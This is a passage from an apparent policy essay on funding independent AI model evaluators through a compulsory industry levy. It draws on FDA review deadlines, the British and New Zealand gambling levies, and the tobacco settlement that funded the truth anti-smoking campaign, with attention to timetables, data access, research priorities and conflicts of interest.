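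A levy could end an evaluator's financial dependence on a developer but still leave the developer in control of the timetable. A company that provides access three weeks before its announced release date limits the examination as effectively as if it had cut the budget. Evidence from drug review suggests that this could matter a good deal, since the deadline effect appears even when nobody's pay changes from week to week.

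An AI evaluator is in a weaker position than the FDA, because a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can miss the deadline or reject the application, which protects patients if the drug is unsafe but may also deny them a useful one. When an AI evaluator runs out of time, the model is usually released anyway, so the evaluator has to choose between a hurried report before the release and a better one after people have started using the model.

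The simplest remedy is to start the review period when the evaluator has everything it needs, including the final version of the model. Suppose a developer plans a release on 1 March and gives access on 1 February, but replaces the model with a new version on 15 February. The evaluator has only two weeks to test the version that people will use. If a rule guaranteed 30 days with the final version, the release could not happen before 17 March, so the developer would have a reason to finalize the model early.

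Evaluators could also adopt the EMA's practice of stopping the review clock, and use it when access fails or the developer is slow to answer. Otherwise, a company could use up the evaluator's time just by being disorganised. Developers will object that a few weeks' delay is expensive in a fast-moving market, and for minor updates they would often be right. Shorter review periods for minor updates would answer much of this objection, provided someone other than the developer decides which updates are minor.

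Speed is not necessarily a problem. Downing's results suggest that a review may end early because the evidence is clear, and many automated tests of AI models take only hours. Evaluations that end on the last possible day with difficult questions still open need the most attention. An AI fund could record how close each evaluation came to its deadline and send a second team to repeat a larger share of those that finished near it. The dispute over Carpenter's data shows that the fund would have to do this for many models before it could tell whether evaluations finished near the deadline caused more problems.

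An AI evaluator should also be able to report that it did not have enough time to pass or fail a system, and list the tests it could not finish, much as the FDA can tell a company that its application is not ready. If customers or regulators treated such a finding as a pass, developers would benefit from giving evaluators less time.

The terms of the levy can ease or worsen these pressures. Drug companies got deadlines in return for their fees, and AI developers would probably ask for the same. A fixed deadline is reasonable if the fund has enough evaluators to meet it. But the law should set a minimum time for an evaluation before anyone negotiates the maximum, and it should not let developers reopen that minimum whenever the levy comes up for renewal.

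## Gambling levies and the choice of research questions

The law requires an FDA reviewer to decide whether a drug is safe and effective. A body that funds research has to choose its own questions, and an industry that influences this choice can protect itself without altering any results. Gambling research is a useful test of whether a levy prevents such influence. New Zealand has charged its gambling industry a levy since 2004, and Britain replaced voluntary donations with a levy in April 2025.

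### Britain's move from donations to a levy

The Gambling Act 2005 allowed British ministers to impose a levy, but they did not do so for almost twenty years. Instead, the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, required each operator to give money every year to organisations working on research, education or treatment. The operator decided how much to give and to whom. Most of the money went to one charity, GambleAware. It asked operators for at least 0.1% of what they kept from customers' bets, but some gave only token sums.

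Gambling operators decided how much funding to give and whether to renew it. They had less direct control over the research questions, because a separate advisory board recommended priorities and the charity GambleAware commissioned the studies. But for a time the chairman of GambleAware, then called the Responsible Gambling Trust, also chaired the bookmakers' trade association.

The levy is a percentage of an operator's gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus what they win back. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the rates.

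| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and suppliers of gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and suppliers of gaming machines | 0.1% |
| Society and local authority lotteries | 0.1% of what remains after prizes and good causes |

Suppose customers of an online casino stake £500 million in a year and win back £400 million. The yield is £100 million and the casino owes a levy of £1.1 million, while a chain of betting shops with the same yield would owe £500,000. The National Lottery pays no levy, because it has its own legal framework and already contributes to similar causes.

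The Gambling Commission calculates each operator's levy from figures the operator must already report. An operator that does not pay before 1 October can lose its licence, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025). Lawmakers could not copy this penalty for AI unless developers also needed a licence to operate.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The UK government had forecast £90 million to £100 million a year by 2027, using industry data. The final total may be lower because the Gambling Commission billed operators for some revenue from customers abroad, then concluded that the levy did not cover it and promised refunds by the end of February 2026.

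#### Who spends the money

The government fixed how to divide the levy before any money came in. The amounts below assume a total of £120 million.

| Purpose | Share | Amount | Who commissions the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
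| Research | 20% | £24 million | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |

Operators do not choose these bodies or decide what each receives, and ministers have taken over much of that power. The UK government's *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025) explains that the culture secretary and the Treasury must both consent to levy spending, while a board of officials monitors the results. The culture department is responsible for gambling policy, and the Treasury collects several billion pounds a year in gambling taxes, so both have an interest in the outcome when a study suggests banning a popular product.

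#### GambleAware's closure

GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory levy but, according to SBC News (2026), had hoped to keep distributing the money. In July 2025 GambleAware (2025) announced that its work would pass to the new commissioners, and it closed on 31 March 2026.

The day before GambleAware closed, its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, sent a critical letter to a parliamentary committee. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), she complained that nobody was in overall charge of the new system, that commissioners had made decisions late, and that important datasets might disappear. GambleAware had distributed £8.3 million in its last year to keep services going during the transition. The charity had reason to be harsh about its successors because it was losing its role to them, but the problems Hargrave described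 are specific enough for others to check.

One case suggests she had a point. Gamban, which makes software for blocking gambling sites, blamed OHID for the closure of a free blocking and support service, saying OHID had refused to fund it because Gamban was a limited company. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OHID added Gamban and six other groups to its prevention fund, which now lists 40 groups. If a levy for AI evaluation replaced existing donations, evaluators could face a similar funding gap of several months, and staff who left for a developer in that time might not come back.

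#### The first research awards

Research gained most from the change. The research councils had awarded only about £2 million for gambling studies since 2019, according to UKRI, so the levy's research share for a single year is worth about twelve times as much. UKRI has used its part in several ways:

- It funded a national evidence centre to coordinate the programme. The University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* names King's College London, Sheffield and Swansea as partners in the centre, which Glasgow leads.
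- It offered up to 20 partnerships as much as £100,000 each to prepare larger projects. Grants Online Local reports that successful teams may later apply for up to £5 million, though UKRI (2025) warned that only some would receive it.
- It opened a call for studies of video games and gambling, with project costs of up to £1 million.
- It is now inviting applications for three-year projects costing up to £2 million each, of which it will pay 80%.

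Applications for the three-year projects close on 8 December 2026, and successful teams must start by October 2027, two and a half years after the levy began. A new fund can collect money much faster than it can find people to fund, and companies paying an AI levy could use a large surplus to argue for a lower rate.

It is too early to judge what the levy has achieved, and the inquiries that began or reported in 2026 have a wider scope. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) concentrates on advertising. In November a body called the Gambling Policy Commission, chaired by the economist Jagjit Chadha, opened a review of gambling law. *Gambling Policy Commission Opens UK Gambling Law Review* (Tupikova, 2026) points out that the commission has not disclosed who pays for it.

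### New Zealand's formula

Britain fixes the rate and spends what comes in. New Zealand works the other way round. Every three years its health ministry costs a strategy for reducing gambling harm, and a formula in the Gambling Act 2003 divides that cost among four sectors: gaming machines in pubs and clubs, casinos, the betting agency TAB NZ, and the national lottery, Lotto NZ. The aim is for each sector to pay in proportion to the harm it causes. Nobody can measure that directly, so the formula uses two substitutes, the money gamblers lose and the number of people who seek treatment:

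levy rate = {[(A × W1) + (B × W2)] × C ± R} ÷ D

- A is the sector's share of all gambling losses in the four sectors.
- B is its share of the people who go to treatment services.
- W1 and W2 are the weights given to A and B, and they add up to 1.
- C is the cost of the whole strategy.
- R corrects for any amount the sector underpaid or overpaid in earlier years.
- D is the amount the Department of Internal Affairs, which regulates gambling, expects gamblers to lose in that sector over the three years.

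The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Strategy to Prevent and Minimise Gambling Harm 2025/26 to 2027/28* (2025) puts the cost at NZ$81.358 million and weights losses at 0.3 and treatment at 0.7. The calculation for pub and club machines also uses the forecasts in the Ministry's *Appendices* (2025).

1. These machines account for 37.1% of losses and 54.3% of people in treatment. The weighted share is (0.371 × 0.3) + (0.543 × 0.7) = 0.491.
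2. That share of the total cost is NZ$39.98 million.
3. The sector underpaid by NZ$1.14 million in earlier years, so it now owes NZ$41.12 million.
4. The Department of Internal Affairs expects gamblers to lose NZ$3,331 million on these machines over three years. Dividing the charge by the losses gives a rate of 1.23%.

The official rate is 1.24%, because the published shares are rounded. The operator pays NZ$1.24 for every NZ$100 that gamblers lose on these machines.

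| Sector | Share of losses | Share of people in treatment | Expected payment over three years | Levy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub and club machines | 37.1% | 54.3% | NZ$41.3 million | 1.24% |
| Casinos | 21.2% | 20.4% | NZ$17.5 million | 0.89% |
| TAB NZ | 13.3% | 10.2% | NZ$8.9 million | 0.74% |
| Lotto NZ | 28.4% | 15.0% | NZ$16.0 million | 0.69% |

Lotto NZ pays a little over half the rate machine operators pay, because relatively few of its customers seek treatment. The ministry also consulted on setting the levy with weights of 0.05 for losses and 0.95 for treatment, which would have added about NZ$3.5 million to the machine operators' bill and cut Lotto NZ's by about NZ$2.7 million.

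This gives each sector a financial interest in which evidence of harm the government trusts. The New Zealand Gambling Commission's *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025) describes a hearing in January 2025 at which the machine operators' association criticised the treatment figures and called the figures on losses completely accurate. Lotto NZ defended the treatment figures as the best available. Each was arguing for the measure that would reduce its own levy. The machine operators had some grounds for complaint, since six new treatment providers had failed to submit their data. A treatment charity made the more basic objection that people with milder problems rarely seek treatment.

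An AI levy that charged companies by risk would invite the same kind of dispute. If the charge depended on the number of reported incidents, for example, a developer would have reason to question how others counted them, and perhaps to report fewer of its own.

#### Who sets the budget

The payers also have a say in the budget, because the Act requires the ministry to consult them. For 2025 to 2028 the ministry asked for NZ$91.8 million, an increase of 20.6%. New Zealand Community Trust, a large gambling machine operator, wanted no increase beyond inflation for service providers. New Zealand's Gambling Commission, an independent body that advises ministers on the levy, recommended keeping the budget at NZ$76.1 million because it had seen no evidence that the strategy reduced harm. Ministers settled on NZ$81.4 million and covered the increase with the ministry's unspent money.

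The Commission's demand for evidence was reasonable, because it had asked for a full review in 2022 and the ministry had not carried one out. But funding for research and evaluation also fell from NZ$5.7 million to NZ$5.0 million, about 6% of the budget, even though the ministry was now planning to evaluate the whole strategy for the first time. An AI fund could easily end up in the same position if it paid for testing models but not for research into whether the tests were any good. Reserving a fixed share of the levy for that research would help the fund defend its budget later.

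New Zealand's approach has a clear advantage over Britain's because its budget does not shrink when gambling losses fall. If losses in Britain fell by a fifth, a levy of £120 million would shrink to £96 million, so successful prevention would reduce the budget for prevention. In New Zealand, the budget would stay the same and the rate on pub and club machines would rise to about 1.55%. However, New Zealand's formula covers only the sectors the law names. Online casinos based overseas have never paid, although some of their customers use the treatment services. That may soon change. *New Zealand Starts Its Auction for 15 Online Casino Licences* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the government began auctioning up to 15 licences in September 2026, and the government intends the licence holders to pay the levy.

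### What voluntary funding did to research

*Fair Game* (2014), by the anthropologists Rebecca Cassidy, Claire Loussouarn and Andrea Pisac, is the best-known account of how industry money affected gambling research. They interviewed researchers, regulators and people in the industry about how studies were produced. They found that the field depended heavily on the industry for money and data, and that funders preferred uncontroversial questions. Much of the research was about "problem gamblers" and how they differed from other people, while far less of it examined the companies, their products or the laws that governed them. The report called for a compulsory levy.

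Interviews are good evidence of how such pressure works, because researchers can describe projects they never proposed, which journals don't record. They are much weaker evidence of how common the pressure is, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and a researcher who gradually came to share the industry's outlook would have no pressure to report.

Reviews of published work show the same imbalance in topics. *Effects of prevention and harm reduction interventions on gambling behaviours and gambling related harm* (2019), by Naomi McMahon and colleagues, covers ten systematic reviews of ways to reduce gambling harm. Most of the underlying studies tested measures aimed at individuals, such as self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask an operator to refuse their bets. Very few tested restrictions on supply, such as fewer machines or shorter opening hours. This fits the interviewees'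 account but does not prove that industry money caused the imbalance. An experiment on 200 gamblers is also much easier to run than one on opening hours across a whole city, and psychologists, who are trained to study individuals, have long been prominent in the field.

#### Tests for a funding effect

A funding effect is a tendency for sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more than other studies do. Researchers have found funding effects in several areas of medicine, but the main tests in gambling research have not shown one. In *Gambling Research and Funding Biases* (2019), Paige Shaffer and colleagues compared papers with and without industry funding, and found that the industry-funded studies were no more likely to confirm or reject their hypotheses. In *Responsible Gambling Research and Industry Funding Biases* (2019), Robert Ladouceur and colleagues examined a much smaller set of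 papers on measures such as self-exclusion, and also found no clear difference.

Several members of both teams had received industry money. That is no reason to dismiss their findings, but the larger study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Counting confirmed hypotheses is a poor way to measure whether results favour the sponsor, because some hypotheses, such as that faster machines cause bigger losses, would embarrass the industry if confirmed.

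These tests also examine only existing studies, so they cannot detect influence over which studies get funded. Suppose that 10% of treatment studies and 60% of product studies produce results awkward for the industry, no matter who pays. A funder could then make awkward results much less common by funding treatment studies instead of product studies.

| Funder | Treatment studies | Product studies | Awkward results expected |
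|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fund | 50 | 50 | 5 + 30 = 35 |
| Industry donors | 90 | 10 | 9 + 6 = 15 |

Every researcher in the example is honest, and comparing the two funders' treatment studies, or their product studies, would show no funding effect. Yet the industry's donations produce fewer than half as many awkward results as the other funder's money. The finding that industry money does not distort individual gambling papers is therefore compatible with the complaint that it distorts the field.

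### The gambler or the machine

British betting shops once had machines on which customers could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. While politicians argued over whether to lower that limit, the Responsible Gambling Trust commissioned a large programme of research on gaming machines. The researchers, whose work appeared in 2014, investigated whether they could use data from the machines to distinguish harmful from harmless play and, if so, how to limit the harmful kind without affecting other customers.

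Both questions are sensible, and accurate answers could help many people, but they are about identifying customers who cannot cope with the existing machine. Neither covers whether a lower maximum stake would reduce harm, which the government had to decide. It cut the maximum to £2 in April 2019. Even if bookmakers sincerely supported the research and published every result, it would still produce evidence for better monitoring of customers rather than for a different machine.

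AI developers could have a similar preference. A fund could spend its whole budget on detecting users who try to misuse a model, and the work might be excellent, but it would not establish whether the company should have released a model capable of that misuse. Developers would have little reason to object to such a programme, so the absence of complaints from them would not show that the fund had chosen its questions well.

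A levy makes questions about products easier to fund, but it does not guarantee that anyone will ask them. UKRI has made a reasonable start. Its call on video games concerns a product, and its call for three-year projects accepts any question about understanding, preventing or treating gambling harm. It drew up the suggested themes for its evidence centre with the other levy commissioners and outside groups, and said the list was not exhaustive (UKRI, 2025).

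Government influence is the more likely problem now. Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports concern that state control will politicise research. UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants* gives this concern some support, since UKRI shares applications with the culture department so that the department can help assess them. Officials may know which evidence would be most useful for policy, but they could also mark down a project that might embarrass their minister, and rejected applicants would find this very hard to prove. An AI fund could let officials suggest topics in public but keep them out of decisions on individual projects.

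### Who controls the data

Gambling companies know what each customer staked, on which game, how fast, and after which promotional offer. Outside researchers can't reconstruct all of this, so a company can decide which questions about its products anyone can answer.

Gambling companies' customer records can be extremely valuable to researchers. *Assessing the Playing Field* (2007), by Richard LaBrie and colleagues at Harvard, used the betting records of more than 40,000 customers of bwin, an online bookmaker that also funded the work. Earlier studies had mostly relied on gamblers' own recollections. The researchers found that most customers bet modestly while a small group bet far more. The records were better evidence than a survey could provide, and the field would have been worse off if the researchers had refused bwin's help. But bwin took part by choice, and other companies could decline.

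The levy has done little to improve researchers' access to gambling companies' data. UKRI forbids collaboration with the industry but may make an exception where researchers need a company's data. The contact must be limited in time and purpose, the company may not fund or co-author the study, and UKRI must approve the arrangement in advance. These are good safeguards against a company that wants to influence a study, but they don't help when a company refuses to take part, because UKRI cannot order it to hand anything over.

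Applicants must also list the data they need and, if they have already secured access, attach a letter from whoever controls it. An operator can therefore weaken a proposal before reviewers read it, by not answering a request for data. Researchers who expect this will tend to choose other questions.

Banks are one alternative source of data. In *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data* (2021), Naomi Muggleton and colleagues used records from a large British bank and found that people who gambled more were more likely to be in financial difficulty. The Gambling Commission has since used bank data to study illegal gambling. *UKGC Study* (2026) reports that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed ones. A licensed operator could not have learned this from its own records, which do not show where else its customers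 gamble.

Bank records show that a customer paid £200 to a casino, but not which game they spent it on or how quickly they lost it. Researchers can use these records to study harm to people but would learn little from them about product design, so relying on them would push research back towards the individual gambler. Regulators can do better by collecting the data themselves. New Zealand's government monitors gaming machines in pubs and clubs electronically, so it does not have to rely on operators to report what customers lose.

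AI evaluators have much the same problem. They can test a model through its public interface, as researchers can study gamblers through bank data, but only the developer has the training records and usage logs. If a levy law provided money without a right to such records, developers would still decide whether evaluators could study many of the most important questions.

### Whether researchers should accept levy money

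Under the donation system, an operator could give less next year if it disliked this year's research. A levy requires the operator to pay the same amount whatever the studies find, and the operator does not know which researcher its money will reach. This does much more to remove researchers' incentive to please a donor than a promise of independence could, and it is the best argument for accepting the money.

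Critics reply that the money still comes from gamblers' losses. In *Assessing whether to receive funding support from tobacco, alcohol, gambling and other dangerous consumption industries* (2007), Peter Adams, a psychologist at the University of Auckland, suggested that recipients of such money consider five things: how far the funder's purposes conflict with their own, how much they rely on the money, how harmful the product is, how publicly the gift associates them with the funder, and how direct the link between them is.

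A levy does well on most of these. The state sets the purpose, the link to the industry is indirect, and no company can put its name on a grant. A levy does not change how harmful the product is, but it may increase researchers' reliance on the industry. British gambling researchers used to receive very little public money, and many of them may soon depend for their jobs on a fund that rises and falls with the industry's revenue. If Parliament banned a very profitable form of online gambling, some of them would lose funding.

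I expect this pressure to be weak for any one researcher, who cannot noticeably affect the industry's revenue and whose grant does not depend on trying. It is stronger for the bodies that run the system, because their budgets depend directly on how much the levy raises. General taxation has a milder form of the same problem, since gambling duties help pay for universities and hospitals, which are not expected to refuse the money. Earmarking makes the connection visible and ties one field's budget to one industry. New Zealand's method, in which the budget does not fall when gamblers lose less, would remove much of the objection.

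In *Gambling Research and Industry Funding* (2020), Peter Collins and colleagues argued that even voluntary industry money can be acceptable with proper safeguards, and that readers should judge a study by its methods. This is right for a single paper, but readers cannot judge the methods of a study that nobody funded, so the argument does not answer the complaint about the choice of questions.

#### Researchers with past industry ties

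The more practical dispute in Britain is over who may apply. UKRI bars companies that pay the levy from receiving research money or adding their own to a project. It also expects researchers not to take funding from those companies while holding a levy grant. For past funding, applicants must instead declare money from operators and from charities with links to the industry, and explain how they will manage any conflict. The UKRI (2026) form also covers membership of campaign groups, and states that a conflict does not necessarily exclude an applicant.

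Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict* reports that a group of public health researchers considered these policies too weak and warned that the resulting research would lead to more harm. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, some academics want a bar of at least three years on anyone GambleAware had funded. Cassidy told the magazine that a gap of five years was good practice. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, responded to such concerns by saying she had been assured of "robust processes", according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*.

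A waiting period serves a purpose, because someone who spent ten years on questions that suited donors may go on asking them out of habit, and a declaration form will not change that. However, UKRI notes that a small number of researchers produced many of the British studies, and for years GambleAware was one of their few sources of funding. A five-year ban would exclude much of the available experience just as the field's budget multiplied. It would also treat researchers who used GambleAware's money to criticise the industry the same as those who never did.

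A narrower rule would let these researchers apply for grants but keep them off the panels that choose the topics and the winners, where their old habits of thought could affect the whole programme. The same rule would suit AI evaluation, which has only a few hundred specialists, many of whom have worked for a frontier developer or received free access to its models. A fund that excluded everyone with such ties would have very few people left to hire, but it could still fill a ten-person selection panel with people who have never depended on a developer.

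## Tobacco settlement money: its conditions, expiry and diversion

Lawmakers can repeal a levy, but a court settlement binds an industry by contract. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued them over the cost of treating sick smokers. Under this Master Settlement Agreement, the companies agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely, with payments worth about $206 billion over the first 25 years. They also paid for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking. The foundation used the money to attack the companies' marketing, and teenage smoking fell. But most of the foundation's income ended after five years, and the states spent nearly all of their settlement payments on things other than discouraging smoking.

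### How the settlement paid for a foundation

The new body was the American Legacy Foundation, renamed Truth Initiative in 2015. The settlement text, published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), sets out three kinds of payment.

| Payment | Amount | Dates | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base payments | $25 million a year | 1999 to 2008 | None |
| Public education fund | $250 million, then $300 million a year | 1999 to 2003 | After the first year, amounts vary with inflation and cigarette sales |
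| Further education payments | $300 million a year | From 2004, with no end date | The companies in the settlement must hold at least 99.05% of the cigarette market |

The first two kinds of payment total $1.7 billion before adjustments. Each company paid in proportion to its market share, and a neutral escrow agent held the money before passing it on.

The companies had no seat on the foundation's board. National associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of the eleven directors. Those six then chose five more with expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health. The companies therefore could not pick the foundation's staff, approve its adverts or cut next year's payment in response to its work. Their influence came from two conditions in the agreement, one on market share and one on advert content.

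### The market-share condition

The companies that signed the settlement raised their prices to pay for it. Manufacturers outside the settlement could therefore sell cheaper cigarettes, and their sales grew. By March 2004 the four largest companies held only 92% to 93% of the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Campaign at Issue*, and the foundation had lost its $300 million a year. Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, told the newspaper that the states had "never anticipated" such a fall.

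This condition was all or nothing, like the public-funding condition on American drug fees. The companies owed $300 million if they held at least 99.05% of the market, and nothing if they held less. A payment proportional to market share would still have been about $278 million at 92.5%.

The states had protected their own income better. Tobacco companies that signed the settlement may reduce their payments to the states if they lose market share to companies that didn't sign. The first two percentage points lost since 1997 don't count. For moderate losses, each further point reduces payments by 3%, so a seven-point loss would reduce them by 15%. The reduction applies only if economists find that the settlement was a significant cause of the loss, and a state can avoid it by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the non-signatories' cost advantage.

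These state laws have a health purpose, because cheap cigarettes from companies outside the settlement would undo part of the price rise that discourages smoking. They also give each state a financial reason to protect the market share of the companies it sued.

A fund for AI evaluation that relied on voluntary pledges would share the foundation's weakness. The White House accord covers six companies, and developers that have not signed avoid the cost of an auditor. A levy can cover newcomers automatically if the law defines payers by their activity instead of naming sectors as New Zealand's gambling levy does.

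### The ban on vilification

The settlement also bars the foundation from lobbying or supporting political candidates. Its education fund may pay only for messages about tobacco's addictiveness, health effects and social costs, and not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company.

This restriction threatened the foundation's most promising approach, which was to tell teenagers about the industry's manipulative marketing. Research had found that such messages worked best on rebellious teenagers, who were also the most likely to start smoking. The foundation built its main campaign, "truth", around them.

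The companies objected as soon as the campaign began in February 2000. That month the foundation withdrew two television adverts, according to Youth Today. No court had ruled against either of them. One showed body bags piling up outside the headquarters of Philip Morris, the largest company. The other showed a teenager with a lie detector trying to interview a tobacco executive.

Lorillard, the oldest of the companies, threatened to withhold its final payment to the education fund. It backed down, but continued to argue in court that the campaign broke the agreement. It singled out four adverts. In one, young people offered a tobacco company a giant shredder for embarrassing documents, such as a 1981 report that described today's teenager as "tomorrow's potential regular customer". In another, a man rang Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because both urine and cigarettes contain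 urea.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. The judges used dictionaries that Lorillard had cited to define vilification as a denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous. The adverts mostly had a friendly tone and drew attention to facts that Lorillard did not dispute. One of the four involved a lie detector, like an advert the foundation had withdrawn six years earlier.

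The foundation did lose its argument that Lorillard could not sue it for breaking an agreement it had never signed. The judges ruled that the states had bound the foundation to the terms when they created it, so the companies could sue over any breach. The foundation kept its adverts but remained open to further lawsuits from the companies it criticised. It could afford to defend itself, but a smaller organisation might have made blander adverts to avoid the risk.

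Developers might ask for a similar clause in an AI levy, perhaps one that forbids evaluators from disparaging them. Companies can already sue for defamation over damaging falsehoods, so a broader clause would mainly help them dispute true criticism. If lawmakers accept such a clause anyway, they could limit it to statements an evaluator knows to be false and let only a public body enforce it.

### Whether the truth campaign reduced smoking

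Most of the evidence comes from comparing places that received different amounts of advertising. Researchers measure the amount in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the audience an advert reaches multiplied by the average number of times those people see it. If adverts reach 80% of a city's teenagers five times each, the city receives 400 points.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues used this measure in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (2005), which combined advertising data for 210 television markets with yearly surveys of about 50,000 school students from 1997 to 2002. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database that rates social programmes, the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the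 campaign. On that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline, or some 300,000 fewer young smokers.

This comparison could mislead if the markets with more advertising also differed in other ways. The study adjusted for income, education, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but it could not adjust for everything. A second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), followed the same people over time, which makes it easier to allow for differences between them. It analysed yearly interviews with 8,904 adolescents and found that every additional 10,000 rating points was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. It estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by 2004.

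#### An experiment that did not work

Researchers also attempted a randomized test, randomly assigning some of a group of matched communities to receive more adverts from the truth campaign. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) report in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* that the extra advertising barely changed how many young people were aware of the campaign, and that smoking did not differ significantly between the communities. The study covered only seven communities, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

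The researchers then compared individual students. They had surveyed 16,327 of them three times between 2000 and 2002. Among those who did not smoke at the start, students who often saw truth adverts had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers than those who rarely saw them. This is weaker evidence, because students who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to the adverts or remembered them better.

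The tobacco industry's own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which ran over the same period, offers a partial check on this problem. Its adverts showed well-behaved teenagers explaining why they did not smoke. Students who remembered these adverts were no less likely to start smoking, which suggests that memory alone does not explain the result for the truth campaign. Students who saw the industry's adverts often had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon, though the study found no difference on its other measures of intention.

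#### How much the evidence supports

Other results are less favourable. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2000 to 2017 and found no link between seeing the adverts at 18 and starting to smoke in the next year or two. However, the campaign mainly targeted people aged 12 to 17, and many future smokers have already started by 18. Florida launched the original truth campaign in 1998 but had cut its budget from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, smoking later rose among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so other changes in Florida could explain the rise.

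The foundation also had a stake in the favourable findings. Its president, Cheryl Healton, co-wrote the 2005 study, and a member of its staff co-wrote Davis's. An AI fund should therefore pay people outside it to test whether its evaluations improve safety.

The campaign probably reduced smoking among teenagers, although the exact size of the effect is unknown. If so, tobacco companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on adverts that left them with fewer future customers. They could object and sue, but they could not lower the payments they had agreed to make.

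### How an endowment kept the foundation going

The foundation's leaders knew when their guaranteed income would end. According to Youth Today, the board decided to invest a third of the settlement money. In practice, the foundation saved about half, spending about $158 million of the roughly $309 million it received each year. Its assets had reached $743 million shortly before the large payments ended.

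The foundation survived on these savings but had to shrink its campaign. Adweek's *Legacy Seeks Out New Backing For Campaign* reported that spending on the truth campaign fell from nearly $113 million in 2001 to $62 million in the year the payments stopped. The foundation's advertising purchases fell from $109 million in 2000 to $32 million in 2009, according to the Partnership to End Addiction, and Healton said the campaign was reaching fewer young people.

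Good investment returns later gave the foundation more freedom. By 2015 it had an endowment of about $1 billion and had disbanded its six-person fundraising team, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Advocacy Group Shows How Rebranding Can Rebuild Momentum*. The team had raised less than $1 million in five years, but few evaluators of any industry could do without one.

The foundation has since been spending its savings. Its net assets fell from $840.5 million in June 2019 (Truth Initiative, 2021) to $576.2 million in June 2025 (Truth Initiative, *Financial Report*, 2025). In the year to June 2025, it spent $106.7 million and earned about $20 million from sources other than investments, so the remaining $86 million or so had to come from the endowment. If investments returned 5% a year and nothing else changed, the money would run out in the ninth year.

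A permanent endowment can usually support spending of about 4% of its value a year. The $200 million annual budget in the earlier AI example would therefore require an endowment of $5 billion, or 25 years of the levy. If a levy instead raised $300 million a year for five years and the fund saved half, it would have $750 million before investment returns, enough to support $30 million a year. That could sustain a small institute if the levy ended, but not one able to test every important model.

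A company can also endow its own overseer, as Meta did through a trust for its Oversight Board. In either case, the payer cannot threaten to withhold money it has already handed over. The public cannot withhold it either, so an endowed evaluator could become complacent without losing income. Public officials choose most of the Truth Initiative's original core of directors, which provides some accountability. An AI fund could add fixed terms for directors and regular outside reviews.

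### What the states did with their money

The foundation's $1.7 billion was less than 1% of the settlement, and the states received nearly all of the rest. The agreement expresses an intention to provide "significant funding for the advancement of public health", according to Truthout's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*, but it lets each state spend the money as it likes.

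Most states have spent very little of their settlement money on tobacco control. In the 2026 budget year, states will collect $21.7 billion from settlement payments and tobacco taxes and spend 3.4% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The group's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* puts the amount at $728.6 million. States spent slightly more than that in 2002, and prices have since risen by roughly 80%. By 2012, spending had fallen to $456.7 million.

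LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports that the state received $94.4 million in its latest payment but directs none of its settlement money specifically to tobacco prevention. The money helps pay for early childhood and health programmes, which may be good uses. But tobacco control has to compete every year with schools, hospitals and tax cuts, which all have more supporters. AI evaluation would face similar competition if the levy meant to fund it went into a government's general budget.

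Oklahoma voters made diversion harder in 2000 by amending the state constitution to put a large part of each payment into a permanent fund, the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund, which may spend only its earnings. Legislators who want to spend the principal must persuade voters to amend the constitution again.

#### Bonds backed by future payments

Some states sold their rights to future settlement payments for money up front. For example, a state expecting $50 million a year for 25 years could sell that right to a public authority for perhaps $600 million, which the authority raises by selling bonds to investors. The state spends the $600 million now, and the investors receive the yearly payments. Washington State sold 29.2% of its future payments this way in 2002, according to a bond document from the Tobacco Settlement Authority.

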